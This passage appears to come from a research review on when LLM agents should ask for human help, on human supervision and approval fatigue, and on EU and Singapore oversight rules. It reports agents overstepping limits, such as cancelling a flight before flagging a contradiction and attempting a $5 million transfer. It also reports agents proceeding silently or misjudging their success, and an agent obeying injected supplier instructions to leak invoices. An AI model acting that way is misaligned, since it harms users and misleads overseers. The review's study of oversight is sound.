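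Models handled 67% of pairs correctly when the problem was a missing tool, but only 28% when two sources contradicted each other. A missing tool is hard to overlook, whereas an agent can pick one of two conflicting dates and continue without anything stopping it. In some tasks, the reason to stop appeared only during the work. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent had already received the warning sign in a tool's output and continued anyway, so more searching would not have helped.

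The models also didn't adjust for the stakes. They declined 63.0% of the time when the action would change something, such as sending an email, and 62.0% of the time when the task was only to report information. If they had weighed the possible loss, they should have declined clearly more often when the action would change something.

Liu and colleagues sorted the runs in which the agent should have stopped by what it did and what it told the user:

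| What the agent did | What it told the user | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Held back | That it was stopping, or a question | 59.9% |
| Held back | Nothing that explained why | 17.8% |
| Went ahead | Nothing about the problem | 19.7% |
| Went ahead | That it had declined, or that there was a problem | 2.6% |

The behaviour in the last row is rare but particularly bad. In one task, a user asks an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one, but the instructions for the new booking contradict each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction, leaving the user with no flight. A test that checked only the agents' messages would count these as successes. In another task, three models tried to transfer $5 million when they should not have, and failed only because the simulated account held too little money.

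A program generated all the tasks and their simulated software, though three reviewers each judged at least 94 of a sample of 100 pairs to be well designed. Each model attempted each task only once. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so the results show whether an agent stops, but not whether it asks a question that would let it finish.

### Mistakes that agents correct alone

An agent that has made a mistake doesn't always need a person's help. *When to Intervene?* examined 1,259 runs, in which agents made 1,403 errors and recovered from 725 of them (52%) without help. They recovered from 54.8% of errors on the desktop and 32.8% on websites. Recovery usually happened within two or three steps, although one took 78.

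In one run, an agent looking for a flight from Seattle typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed on the next step and reopened the airline's site three steps later. The result was visible on the screen, which is probably why the agent caught the mistake so quickly. The missing values in HiL-Bench produce no such sign. For example, an agent that picks its own limit for a quick pit stop still gets a normal-looking number.

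Recovery also depended on the model and on earlier errors in the run. On the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9%. After recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of those of a different type. They may have learned from the first mistake, or some types of error may be easier to fix.

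Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they recovered from every error, but only 18.0% of those in which they recovered from some errors, about the same as when they recovered from none (20.6%).

When an agent makes an error, the study's own predictor, ReCoF, tries to predict for a supervisor whether the agent will fix it. ReCoF uses the goal and up to five recent steps, and combines patterns from past runs with a language model's assessment of the current one. Across the three models tested, it caught 59% to 75% of the errors that would persist, and about 70% of its warnings were correct. A language model given the same information without the past patterns caught 44% to 57%.

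Prediction is possible, but a person relying on it would still miss at least a quarter of the lasting errors and respond to many that needed no help. The researchers did not intervene in any run, so it isn't known whether acting on these warnings would raise the success rate. The critic that Vasudev and colleagues tested also predicted failure well, but it was still harmful.

### How well agents predict their own success

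An agent that could estimate its chance of success could decide for itself when to ask for help. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can make this estimate in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, using 100 software tasks from the same collection that HiL-Bench uses. One copy of a model did the task, and another copy estimated the probability that the work would succeed. The second copy could read files but not run tests.

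| Model | Actual success | Average prediction a quarter of the way through | Halfway | Three-quarters | After seeing the finished work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

After seeing the finished work, every model predicted at least twice as many successes as there were. Gemini's predictions were even higher before the work began, averaging a 99% chance of success.

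The models' confidence fell as the work went on, but by about the same amount in runs that succeeded and runs that failed. Claude's fell slightly further in the successful ones. The drop is therefore useless as a sign that an agent needs help, because it would bring a person into successful and failing runs alike.

Calibration on average is not enough to identify which tasks an agent should hand over. Claude's average prediction matched its true success rate of 27% at some point between the halfway and three-quarter marks, but a model that predicted 27% for every task would also be right on average. To be useful for deciding when to hand over, the estimates must be lower for the tasks the agent will fail. Kaddour and colleagues measured this as the chance that a random success gets a higher estimate than a random failure, where 50% is guessing. The three models scored between 51% and 58%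 after finishing the work and slightly better before starting it (53% to 64%), although with 100 tasks the difference could be luck.

Across all the models and methods, 62% of the estimates of success for failed tasks were 70% or higher. An agent that called for help only when its estimate fell below 70% would therefore miss most of its failures.

Telling the second copy to look for bugs, rather than to check whether the work was correct, reduced the overconfidence by up to 15 points. In one task where the change failed, the ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line change and gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer followed the code further, found that another function would drop the new field, and gave it 25%. But for GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered all estimates about equally, so the model became less confident but no better at spotting failures. The instruction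 seemed to help Gemini and Claude tell good work from bad, though those gains could be due to chance.

Training can improve an agent's estimates of whether it will succeed. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state its confidence at every step of simulated household tasks. After each task, the model received a reward of 1 − (*c* − *Y*)² for each step, where *c* is the confidence stated at that step and *Y* is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed.

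This reward is highest on average when the agent states its true chance of success. If that chance is 30%, an agent that states 30% receives an average reward of 0.79, while one that states 90% receives 0.43. Training reduced the typical difference between stated confidence and actual success rate from 0.42 to below 0.12, without lowering the agent's success rate.

Hathidara then compared several of the agent's attempts at the same task to see what it had learned. The trained agent could tell from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much less able to tell good attempts at the same task from bad ones. Such an agent could hand over a hard task at the start, but it would probably not notice that it had just made a mistake in a task it can usually do. Larger models may learn more from the same training.

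### Asking in everyday use

According to *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), Anthropic puts Claude in ambiguous situations during training and reinforces the choice to pause instead of assuming. Anthropic's study of Claude Code suggests that this has had an effect. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. It also asked more than twice as often on those tasks as on the simplest ones, while users interrupted only slightly more often.

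Claude asks more questions on complex tasks, but this does not establish that it knows when it needs help. An agent that did know would probably show the same pattern, since complex tasks usually leave more unsaid, but an agent that asked questions at fixed intervals would also ask more on longer tasks. Anthropic cautions that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions, and that features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude presents a plan for approval before starting, may affect the figures.

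User interruptions are also a poor standard for how often an agent should ask for help. People interrupt when they notice a problem, and they can miss the same problems the agent misses. If users became less attentive, they would interrupt less, and Claude's questions would outnumber their interruptions by more even though its judgment had not changed.

HiL-Bench shows that the number of questions an agent asks is a poor measure of how well it finds the gaps in a task. Claude Opus 4.6 asked 4.5 questions per database task and 4.7 per software task, but it found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks and only 35% in the software tasks, where about three-quarters of its questions did not address a gap. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models know so much about ordinary programming practice that they fill gaps in software tasks with plausible defaults.

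Anthropic's finding that Claude asks often is compatible with the finding that it missed many gaps, because the field data measure how often the agent asks, while HiL-Bench measures whether it asks about the right things. HiL-Bench can do this because its designers know every gap, whereas in ordinary use nobody has a list of the questions an agent should have asked.

A company could still use its own records to estimate the two components of Ask-F1, precision and recall. For precision, it could check how often an answer changed what the agent did next. For recall, it could sample failed jobs and look for missing facts that the user could have supplied. Anthropic's published figures include neither estimate.

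An agent's failure to ask for help matters most when people rarely check its work, as when experienced users let Claude Code run without approving each action. In Anthropic's data from other companies' agents, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Safety on complex tasks therefore depends more on the agent deciding to stop, and a wrong assumption can carry through more steps before anyone notices it.

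## Whether a person can take over when asked

An agent can hand over at the right moment and still get little help, because the person who receives the task hasn't followed it. Suppose an airline's LLM agent spends an hour on a disrupted trip and then transfers the customer to an employee. The employee may know the fare rules better than the agent, but doesn't know which flights the agent has ruled out, what it has told the customer, or whether it is holding a seat. Not knowing this lowers the employee's chance of success (*q* in the decision rule), so the handover may not be worthwhile even if it appears to be.

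### Why automation leaves people the hardest cases

In *Ironies of Automation*, the classic account of this problem in industrial plants and aircraft, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers leave operators the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. Operators then have to watch the system and take over when it goes wrong. Taking over demands more skill than routine operation because the process is usually behaving abnormally, but automation has removed the routine work that kept up operators' skills.

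Automation also removes operators' knowledge of what is happening now. Operators who ran a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must suddenly take over from a machine doesn't have that time and has to act on very little information.

Asking the operator to watch more closely doesn't solve this. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.

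The problem gets worse as automation improves. If an agent completes 60 of 100 customer requests, its human colleagues handle the other 40 and see plenty of ordinary cases. If it completes 98, they see only two, probably the strangest. Bainbridge suggested that the most successful systems may therefore need the most spending on operator training. The paper draws on industrial experience and reports no original experiment. Its point about knowing the current state of the work applies directly to software agents, though their operators don't need the physical skills it also discusses, such as timing control movements.

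Researchers now call that knowledge situation awareness, which means noticing the relevant facts, understanding them and anticipating what will happen next. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes drivers who followed their navigation systems into rivers and students who followed a robot away from the fire exits in a simulated emergency. If the agent books the wrong date, an employee who has lost situation awareness doesn't know which date is right, while one with automation bias may see the mistake but assume the agent had a reason.

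### Drivers who looked at the obstacle and hit it

Experiments with cars show that paying attention isn't enough to ensure that a person takes over when needed. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) reports three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers supervised a highly reliable self-driving system for 30 minutes. The vehicle ahead then moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag that the driver had to avoid without any prompt from the system.

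The researchers had explained the system's limits and the driver's duty to supervise it, and reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. But of the 76 drivers for whom the paper gives a crash rate, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking at it. Only drivers with high trust in the car crashed, and requiring hands on the wheel did not change how drivers responded. The drivers who crashed saw the object but didn't understand in time that they had to act.

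Automation seems to delay reactions more generally. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* found that drivers in a simulator began to avoid hazards significantly later when supervising an automated car than when driving themselves.

A person supervising an agent similarly watches a long run of correct work and has to recognise the one exception. Because expectations affect how people interpret what they see, a developer who expects correct code may read a faulty line and think it makes sense.

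The largest difference is time, because a driver has only seconds to react, while an agent can often stop and wait hours for its operator. The drivers also got no request to take over, whereas a handover alerts the operator that something needs attention. The operator's job is harder in one respect, because the agent's mistake may be in a file that nobody has opened, while the drivers' obstacle was in plain view. The experiment also doesn't test Bainbridge's point about practice, because drivers don't lose their skill in 30 minutes.

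### How well people follow an agent's work

People can quickly become supervisors when they work with an agent. *From Assistants to Agents* (Appelt and Glauben, 2026) compared two modes of the programming tool GitHub Copilot, an assistant built into the code editor and an agent, in an experiment with 24 developers who were getting to know an existing codebase. With the agent, developers moved from active collaboration to passive supervision. Average completion time fell by 61.7% and reported workload fell by 57.4%, but the code was not significantly more correct.

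With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference in correctness. It also doesn't show whether the developers could have taken over afterwards. But the purpose of such tasks is to learn the code, and some of the time the agent saved was probably time they would have spent learning it.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured how often supervisors catch mistakes. They had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with an agent that wrote the code. In a third of the tasks, the code was correct. In another third, it failed the automatic checks, with a comment explaining the problem. In the rest, it passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement. The instructions had warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

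Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects (39%). In 79% of the tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Those who fixed it also spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading and thinking.

A visible failure may restore attention only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task that had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Detection could be even worse at work, because two-thirds of the tasks in this experiment contained a defect, and people using a good agent have far less reason to be suspicious.

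Giving people more to do doesn't reliably help either. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), a study from Delft University of Technology and the University of Queensland, 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulation. The agent wrote a plan, then carried it out step by step. Depending on the group, participants could edit the plan, approve or change each action, do both, or do neither. The table shows how often the final result was correct in three of the tasks and on average.

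| Task | What the agent got wrong | No involvement | Person checks actions | Person edits plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | The plan merged them into one step | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Weekday alarms | Nothing in the plan | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Trip to Japan | Good plan, but often an unsuitable itinerary | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average of all six tasks | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

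People rescued some runs of the currency and trip tasks, but they made some correct plans for the alarm task wrong. Being involved also increased their mental load and lowered their confidence. In the currency task, participants who could only check actions never succeeded, because they could not add the missing step once the plan was running. A person who takes over may therefore notice a problem but be unable to fix it.

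Involvement also did not teach participants when to trust the agent. They correctly judged the three correct plans 75% to 97% of the time, but the three flawed ones only 3% to 27% of the time, so they mostly trusted a plan whether or not it was right. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old and weak model. A current agent would make fewer of these mistakes, but by Bainbridge's argument, its users would then get less practice at finding them.

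### Approval fatigue

People who get many requests for approval may stop reading them closely, which researchers call approval fatigue. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that reading a change, working out what it should do and testing it take far longer than clicking "approve".

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that weak human review contributed to 105 of 290 incident reports. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, which experienced Claude Code users use more often than less experienced ones. In 31, the approval request didn't make clear what the action would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

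The best long-term data come from reviews of code that agents submitted to public software projects. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews over about seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between a reviewer's first tenth of reviews and the last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about all code.

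Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload explains this better than justified trust, because justified trust shouldn't reduce the effort of inspection. That inference is weak, since better code also gives reviewers less to comment on. Yu and colleagues didn't measure the code's quality, so the agents may have improved. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds pressure to deliver as another possible reason for repeated approval.

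None of these studies measures how many harmful actions a reviewer catches after 10, 100 or 300 requests. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a tiring reviewer and found that sending every action for review could be less safe than sending fewer. But how quickly real reviewers tire is still unknown.

When an agent asks less often, the person has more unseen work to catch up on at each handover. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which took at most ten steps before a person intervened. A person can easily catch up on ten steps, but an agent that worked for a day and stopped every ten steps would make a great many requests.

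### Asking for reasons before approval

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that developers should make approval more demanding at important moments. They propose that people record their own view or decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, so that it doesn't shape their judgment. At high-stakes moments, the software would also ask questions such as what assumption the approval rests on. For consequential actions, it would require an explicit check and might offer several options instead of one to accept or reject.

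The case for this fits the driving results, in which drivers who crashed had the wrong expectation. Bainbridge also observed that skilled operators carry predictions in their heads rather than raw readings. An employee who writes "this should change the date and nothing else" has a prediction to compare with what the agent proposes. Mitchell and colleagues give another reason for it. If developers treat approvals as a sign of good work when training agents, careless approvals will teach the agents to write plans that are easy to approve.

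The most obvious drawback of requiring written reasons is the time they take. If each reason takes 30 seconds, a reviewer with 200 requests a day would spend 100 minutes writing them, while one with ten requests would spend five minutes. If one request in 100 is harmful, and writing a reason leads the reviewer to stop 30% of the harmful requests that would otherwise go through, the requirement prevents at most one harm in about 333 requests. It is therefore worthwhile only if that harm is more than about 333 times as bad as the effort of writing one reason. That could be true of a large payment, but not of renaming a file.

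People may also write reasons without thinking. Plant managers used to make operators keep a log to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge noted that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A tired reviewer can type "looks fine" every time, or have another AI write the reasons. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. They drew their proposals from research on other kinds of automation and did not test them on agents.

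They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions the user has to authorise. Results from Dissanayake and colleagues give some support to both sides. Participants with more experience of agents were no better at fixing hidden defects, so use alone doesn't seem to teach people to supervise. But the share they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after they saw how their first three solutions had done. Practice with the tasks may explain part of that rise.

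Feedback of this kind is rare at work, because a missed defect may surface months later or never. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often on purpose, because operators would stop trusting it. Telling reviewers about each planted error right after they decide might reduce that risk.

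Written reasons seem worth trying for a small number of high-stakes or irreversible actions, once automatic checks have dealt with the routine ones. Asking for them on every request would probably add to the fatigue they are meant to prevent.

### What a usable handover contains

A good handover replaces the 15 to 30 minutes that plant operators spent getting a feel for the process. Suppose a storm has cancelled the flight of a customer who is travelling with a dog, and the airline's agent can't tell whether the rules allow a transfer to a partner airline. Its message to an employee might contain the following:

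| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| State of the work | The old ticket is still valid for a refund. The agent has booked nothing and is holding one partner seat. |
| What the agent tried | It searched the airline's own flights until tomorrow night and found none that takes a dog. It has not confirmed the partner's pet rules. |
| Decision needed | May this customer move to the partner airline at the airline's expense? |
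| Options | Partner flight today ($240); own flight in two days, with a hotel ($310); refund |
| Deadline | The partner seat expires at 16:30, in 40 minutes. |
| Safe state | If nobody answers, the agent lets the seat go, keeps the old ticket and tells the customer. |

The state of the work has to include the relevant history, because a request can look harmless by itself. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor, and neither the file name nor the recipient reveals the problem.

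They tested four versions of the approval screen on 80 volunteers, each of whom used one version and made 12 decisions.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
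| The same facts, with the consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

With better information, volunteers approved less than half as many harmful requests, but they took about twice as long and refused a few more legitimate ones. Most of the improvement came from adding facts, and the further gain from organising them could be due to chance. Half of the requests were harmful, so the volunteers had good reason to be careful. People who see only one harmful request in a thousand would probably miss a larger share of them.

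A more detailed record of an agent's work is not always better. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 participants. Participants found the full record of the agent's steps long and repetitive, and they missed small but important errors. One participant believed a log entry that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, though the cart held two. Information about the state of the work should therefore come from the booking system or the cart itself, not from the agent's account.

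People who accepted a wrong answer often did so because the agent's process seemed reasonable. A list of what the agent tried can mislead people in the same way, so the agent should also state what it assumed and what it didn't check. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a screen that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but they were not meaningfully more accurate and were more confident when they missed an error.

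The agent should ask a question that the person can answer and offer options that they have the power to carry out. Participants in the currency task who could only check actions had no such option. If the agent prefers one option, the message could withhold that preference until the employee has chosen, as Mitchell and colleagues' first proposal would require. The employee should have enough time before the deadline to read the message and check its main facts. If the agent waits until five minutes before the seat expires, the employee can do little more than guess.

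A safe state matters most when nobody answers the agent. Bainbridge recommended automatic shut-down wherever it is simple and cheap. Much office work fits that description, since an agent can usually stop halfway through a spreadsheet without harm. In other tasks, whether the agent can stop safely depends on the order of its steps. Some models in the tests by Liu and colleagues cancelled a flight too early. If they had asked before cancelling, the customer could have kept the old flight while waiting for an answer.

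Some work can't be paused safely while a person takes over. An aircraft can't shut down in the air, and some reactor faults develop within seconds. Bainbridge saw no useful role for a human takeover in failures that fast. The automatic response has to be reliable, and if it can't be, nobody should build a plant whose failure would have unacceptable consequences. An agent that defends a computer network during an attack may be in a similar position, because the attack continues while someone reads the handover.

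## What laws and policy proposals assume about human involvement

Human oversight of an agent works only if somebody is present, knows enough to judge its work, pays attention and gets its questions in time. The experiments give reasons to doubt each condition. Even so, the European Union has made human oversight a legal duty for some AI systems, and Singapore has published detailed guidance on when agents should stop for approval.

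### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), these include systems used in critical areas of education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine. Because the category depends on what a system is for, an agent that screens job applicants would normally count, while one that rebooks flights probably wouldn't, even if it never consulted anyone.

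Under Article 14, providers (the companies that develop these systems) must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
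- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it

Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use the systems. According to Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, the provider builds in the controls, and the deployer appoints people with the competence, training and authority to use them. A skilled recruiter may see that an agent has wrongly rejected an applicant, but can't reverse the decision without the authority to do so.

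Neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

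Systems on the market before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The exemption also covers new copies of an old system, so a company could start using a hiring agent in 2029 without either duty if the same version was already on sale in 2027. LLM agents change often, so their exemption depends largely on whether regulators treat a new model as a significant change.

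The same regulation weakened Article 4, a broader rule about competence that used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level. The European Union says the old duty was a burden, particularly for smaller companies. Article 26 will still require overseers of high-risk systems to be competent, but most people who guide agents at work, including most programmers, don't oversee such systems. A minimum standard might have helped them, since in Anthropic's data on coding sessions most of the benefit of expertise came between the novice and intermediate levels.

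The AI Act deals with inattention mainly by making overseers aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on providers and does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. For example, a reviewer with 200 requests a day may know about automation bias and still approve too quickly. Similarly, some drivers in the driving experiments hit the object even though they knew the car's limits.

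How much the law achieves will depend on how regulators check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that test whether the oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a system has a stop button and a warning about its limits, but not whether the warning helps people find defects. The programmers Dissanayake and colleagues studied had such a warning and still missed most of the hidden defects.

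Article 14 does not require the system to recognise when it needs help. People have to notice malfunctions, and the system has to make this possible. A regulator could argue that nobody can effectively oversee an agent that never asks for help, and a provider could build in such requests as one way to comply. But the wording leaves this open, and the 2026 amendment did not change the text of Article 14 or Article 26.

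### Singapore's guidance on approval points

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote its framework specifically for agents, as guidance rather than law. IMDA released the first version on January 22, 2026, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The current version, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), is from May. IMDA accepts that people can't continuously watch every agent once an organisation has many, so the framework concentrates on choosing when an agent must stop.

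It recommends approval for four kinds of action: high-stakes ones, such as editing sensitive data; irreversible ones, such as payments; unusual ones, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median; and any others that users specify, such as purchases above a certain amount. If the supervisor is unreachable, the software should refuse the action by default.

CodeBuddy, a programming agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, is one of the framework's examples. It reads files without asking. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a command can be permanent for a project. If a developer has permanently allowed a command that fetches documentation, CodeBuddy can still ask before running a similar one that also writes an unexpected file. It also explains complicated commands in plain language, including their side effects.

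In its framework, IMDA asks deployers to be aware of automation bias and to ensure that overseers have expertise in the work they review. It warns that people who have an agent write software for them may be unable to judge whether the code is sound. It also asks organisations to audit the reviewers, for example by tracking how often they reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond.

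These measurements are useful but ambiguous. An override rate of 1% could mean that the agent gets 1% of its actions wrong and the reviewer stops all of them, or that it gets 20% wrong and the reviewer stops one in twenty of those. An organisation can tell these cases apart only if it knows which actions were wrong, for instance because it planted some of the errors. Response time may be more informative, since programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they fixed the hidden defect.

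Two of the framework's other recommendations could backfire. It advises keeping approval requests short instead of showing long logs. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw only a short description approved harmful requests most often, and those who saw a clear statement of the consequences approved them least often. Requests can therefore be brief, but they must contain the right facts. The framework also suggests showing the reviewer a confidence score. Kaddour and colleagues found that agents were overconfident, so an agent's own score could reassure a reviewer who should be suspicious.

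The framework comes closer than the AI Act to expecting agents to know when to ask, but it doesn't require this. One of its sample controls is to instruct the agent to summarise its understanding and request clarification before proceeding. It also recommends testing, before deployment, whether the agent seeks approval when the organisation's policy requires it. Such a test would catch an agent that makes a payment without permission, but not one that fills in a missing fact with a guess. Asking before the work starts isn't enough either, since most of the gaps in HiL-Bench's tasks became apparent only during the work.

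| Condition | EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Someone is present | Deployers must assign overseers | The software refuses an action if no supervisor can be reached |
| They know enough | Competence, training and authority | Expertise in the work, and training on how agents fail |
| They pay attention | Awareness of automation bias | Audits of override rates and response times |
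| They get the question in time | No duty on the agent to ask | Fixed approval points, alerts for unusual behaviour, and tests of whether the agent seeks approval |

### Whether developers should stop short of full autonomy

Some researchers want developers to limit how autonomous agents can be. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, rank agents by how much of the program the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output doesn't affect what the software does next. At successively higher levels, the model chooses between paths, selects tools and their inputs, and decides whether to continue. At the highest level, a fully autonomous agent writes and runs its own code beyond limits set in advance.

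This differs from the usual meaning of "fully autonomous," which is working without human input. An airline agent with a dozen fixed tools would not be fully autonomous on this scale even if it rebooked flights all day without contacting anyone.

Mitchell and colleagues reviewed research, product descriptions and news articles to identify how agents could support or threaten 14 values, including accuracy and truthfulness. They conclude that the risks to people, especially to their safety, rise as users give up control. Up to the fourth level, developers decide what code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting third parties. An agent that writes new code can create unforeseen security breaches. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people discovered the error by comparing different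 warning systems.

They find no clear benefit in full autonomy that would justify these risks. But they also list ways more autonomy could make agents more helpful and efficient, so the claim can only be about the last step, from some human control to none. The claim also assumes that human control works. The people who caught the false alarm could check independent warning systems. Someone who approves the vast majority of an agent's commands, as Claude Code's users do, may have no independent information and may not be reading the requests. An unreliable veto is still better than none if everything else stays the same, but it could do harm if a company relies on it to justify giving an agent more dangerous tools.

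Zou and colleagues, whose survey supplied the three forms of human input, take a more gradual position. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence*, argue that developers should build systems in which people and agents work together before they pursue full autonomy. They give three reasons: agents invent facts, they misread vague instructions, and the law has no clear way to hold them responsible for harm. A person can correct the facts, clarify the instructions and take responsibility. They express the trade-off as a formula for the usefulness of a system:

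*U* = *V* × *S* − human cost − error cost

Here *V* is the value of a completed task and *S* is the success rate. The best amount of human involvement maximizes *U*. Zou and colleagues use the formula to answer the objection that people are slow, expensive and sometimes wrong. A person's time may cost less than the errors it prevents, and poor feedback may still contain knowledge that the agent lacks.

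The same formula can also favour autonomy. In the earlier booking example (100 for a success, −400 for a failure and −20 for a question), asking an able helper was clearly worthwhile for an agent that succeeded 60% of the time alone. With the same values, asking lowers *U* from 85 to 70 for an agent whose success rate would rise only from 97% to 98%. Zou and colleagues accept that the best level of human involvement will fall as agents improve, but they don't estimate the formula's terms for any task. Their general advice therefore depends on how good agents were in 2025, and by late 2026 it is probably right for some jobs and wrong for others.

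Naming a human supervisor makes it easier to decide whom to blame, but the arrangement is unfair and does little for safety if the supervisor has no realistic chance of catching mistakes.

### Certifying an agent's level of autonomy

The Knight Institute essay *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a choice that developers should make deliberately for each use. It proposes that they prove their choice with an "autonomy certificate", which states the highest of the essay's five levels at which an agent may operate. The developer would give an outside body (a government agency such as AISI, a nonprofit or a company) a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a documented argument that the agent never exceeds a certain level. The outside body would run its own private tests, then issue the certificate or send the case back.

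Each certificate would apply to one combination of model, instructions, tools and working environment, and the developer would have to renew it when any of these changed. Other developers and their agents could read it before deciding whether to work with the agent. This could help because a team of only L1 agents would wait for orders, while a team of L5 agents might communicate too little for anyone to steer or audit it.

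The proposal's weakness is that a certificate describes only how much the agent involves its user and not what that involvement achieves. An L4 agent stops for approval of important actions, but its certificate would be the same whether the approver studied each request or clicked "yes" every time. The essay lists such rubber-stamping as an open problem at L4. Users can also change how an agent works after it is certified, as experienced Claude Code users do when they turn on automatic approval, so a certifier would have to test every setting users can change.

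Certifiers could get some of their evidence from an agent's code. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) score the software around the model without running the agent, which is cheap and avoids the risk that the agent does damage during the test. They tried this on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source toolkit for agents. Three researchers scored each application's autonomy as low, middle or high on five attributes.

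| Attribute | Low autonomy | High autonomy | Applications scored low / middle / high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code | 0 / 2 / 8 |
| Environment | Limited internet access, memory and computing | Free access to the internet and its own computer | 1 / 2 / 7 |
| Orchestration | Agents interact in a fixed order | No limit on their interactions | 2 / 5 / 3 |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Never consults the user | 2 / 1 / 7 |
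| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | 5 / 5 / 0 |

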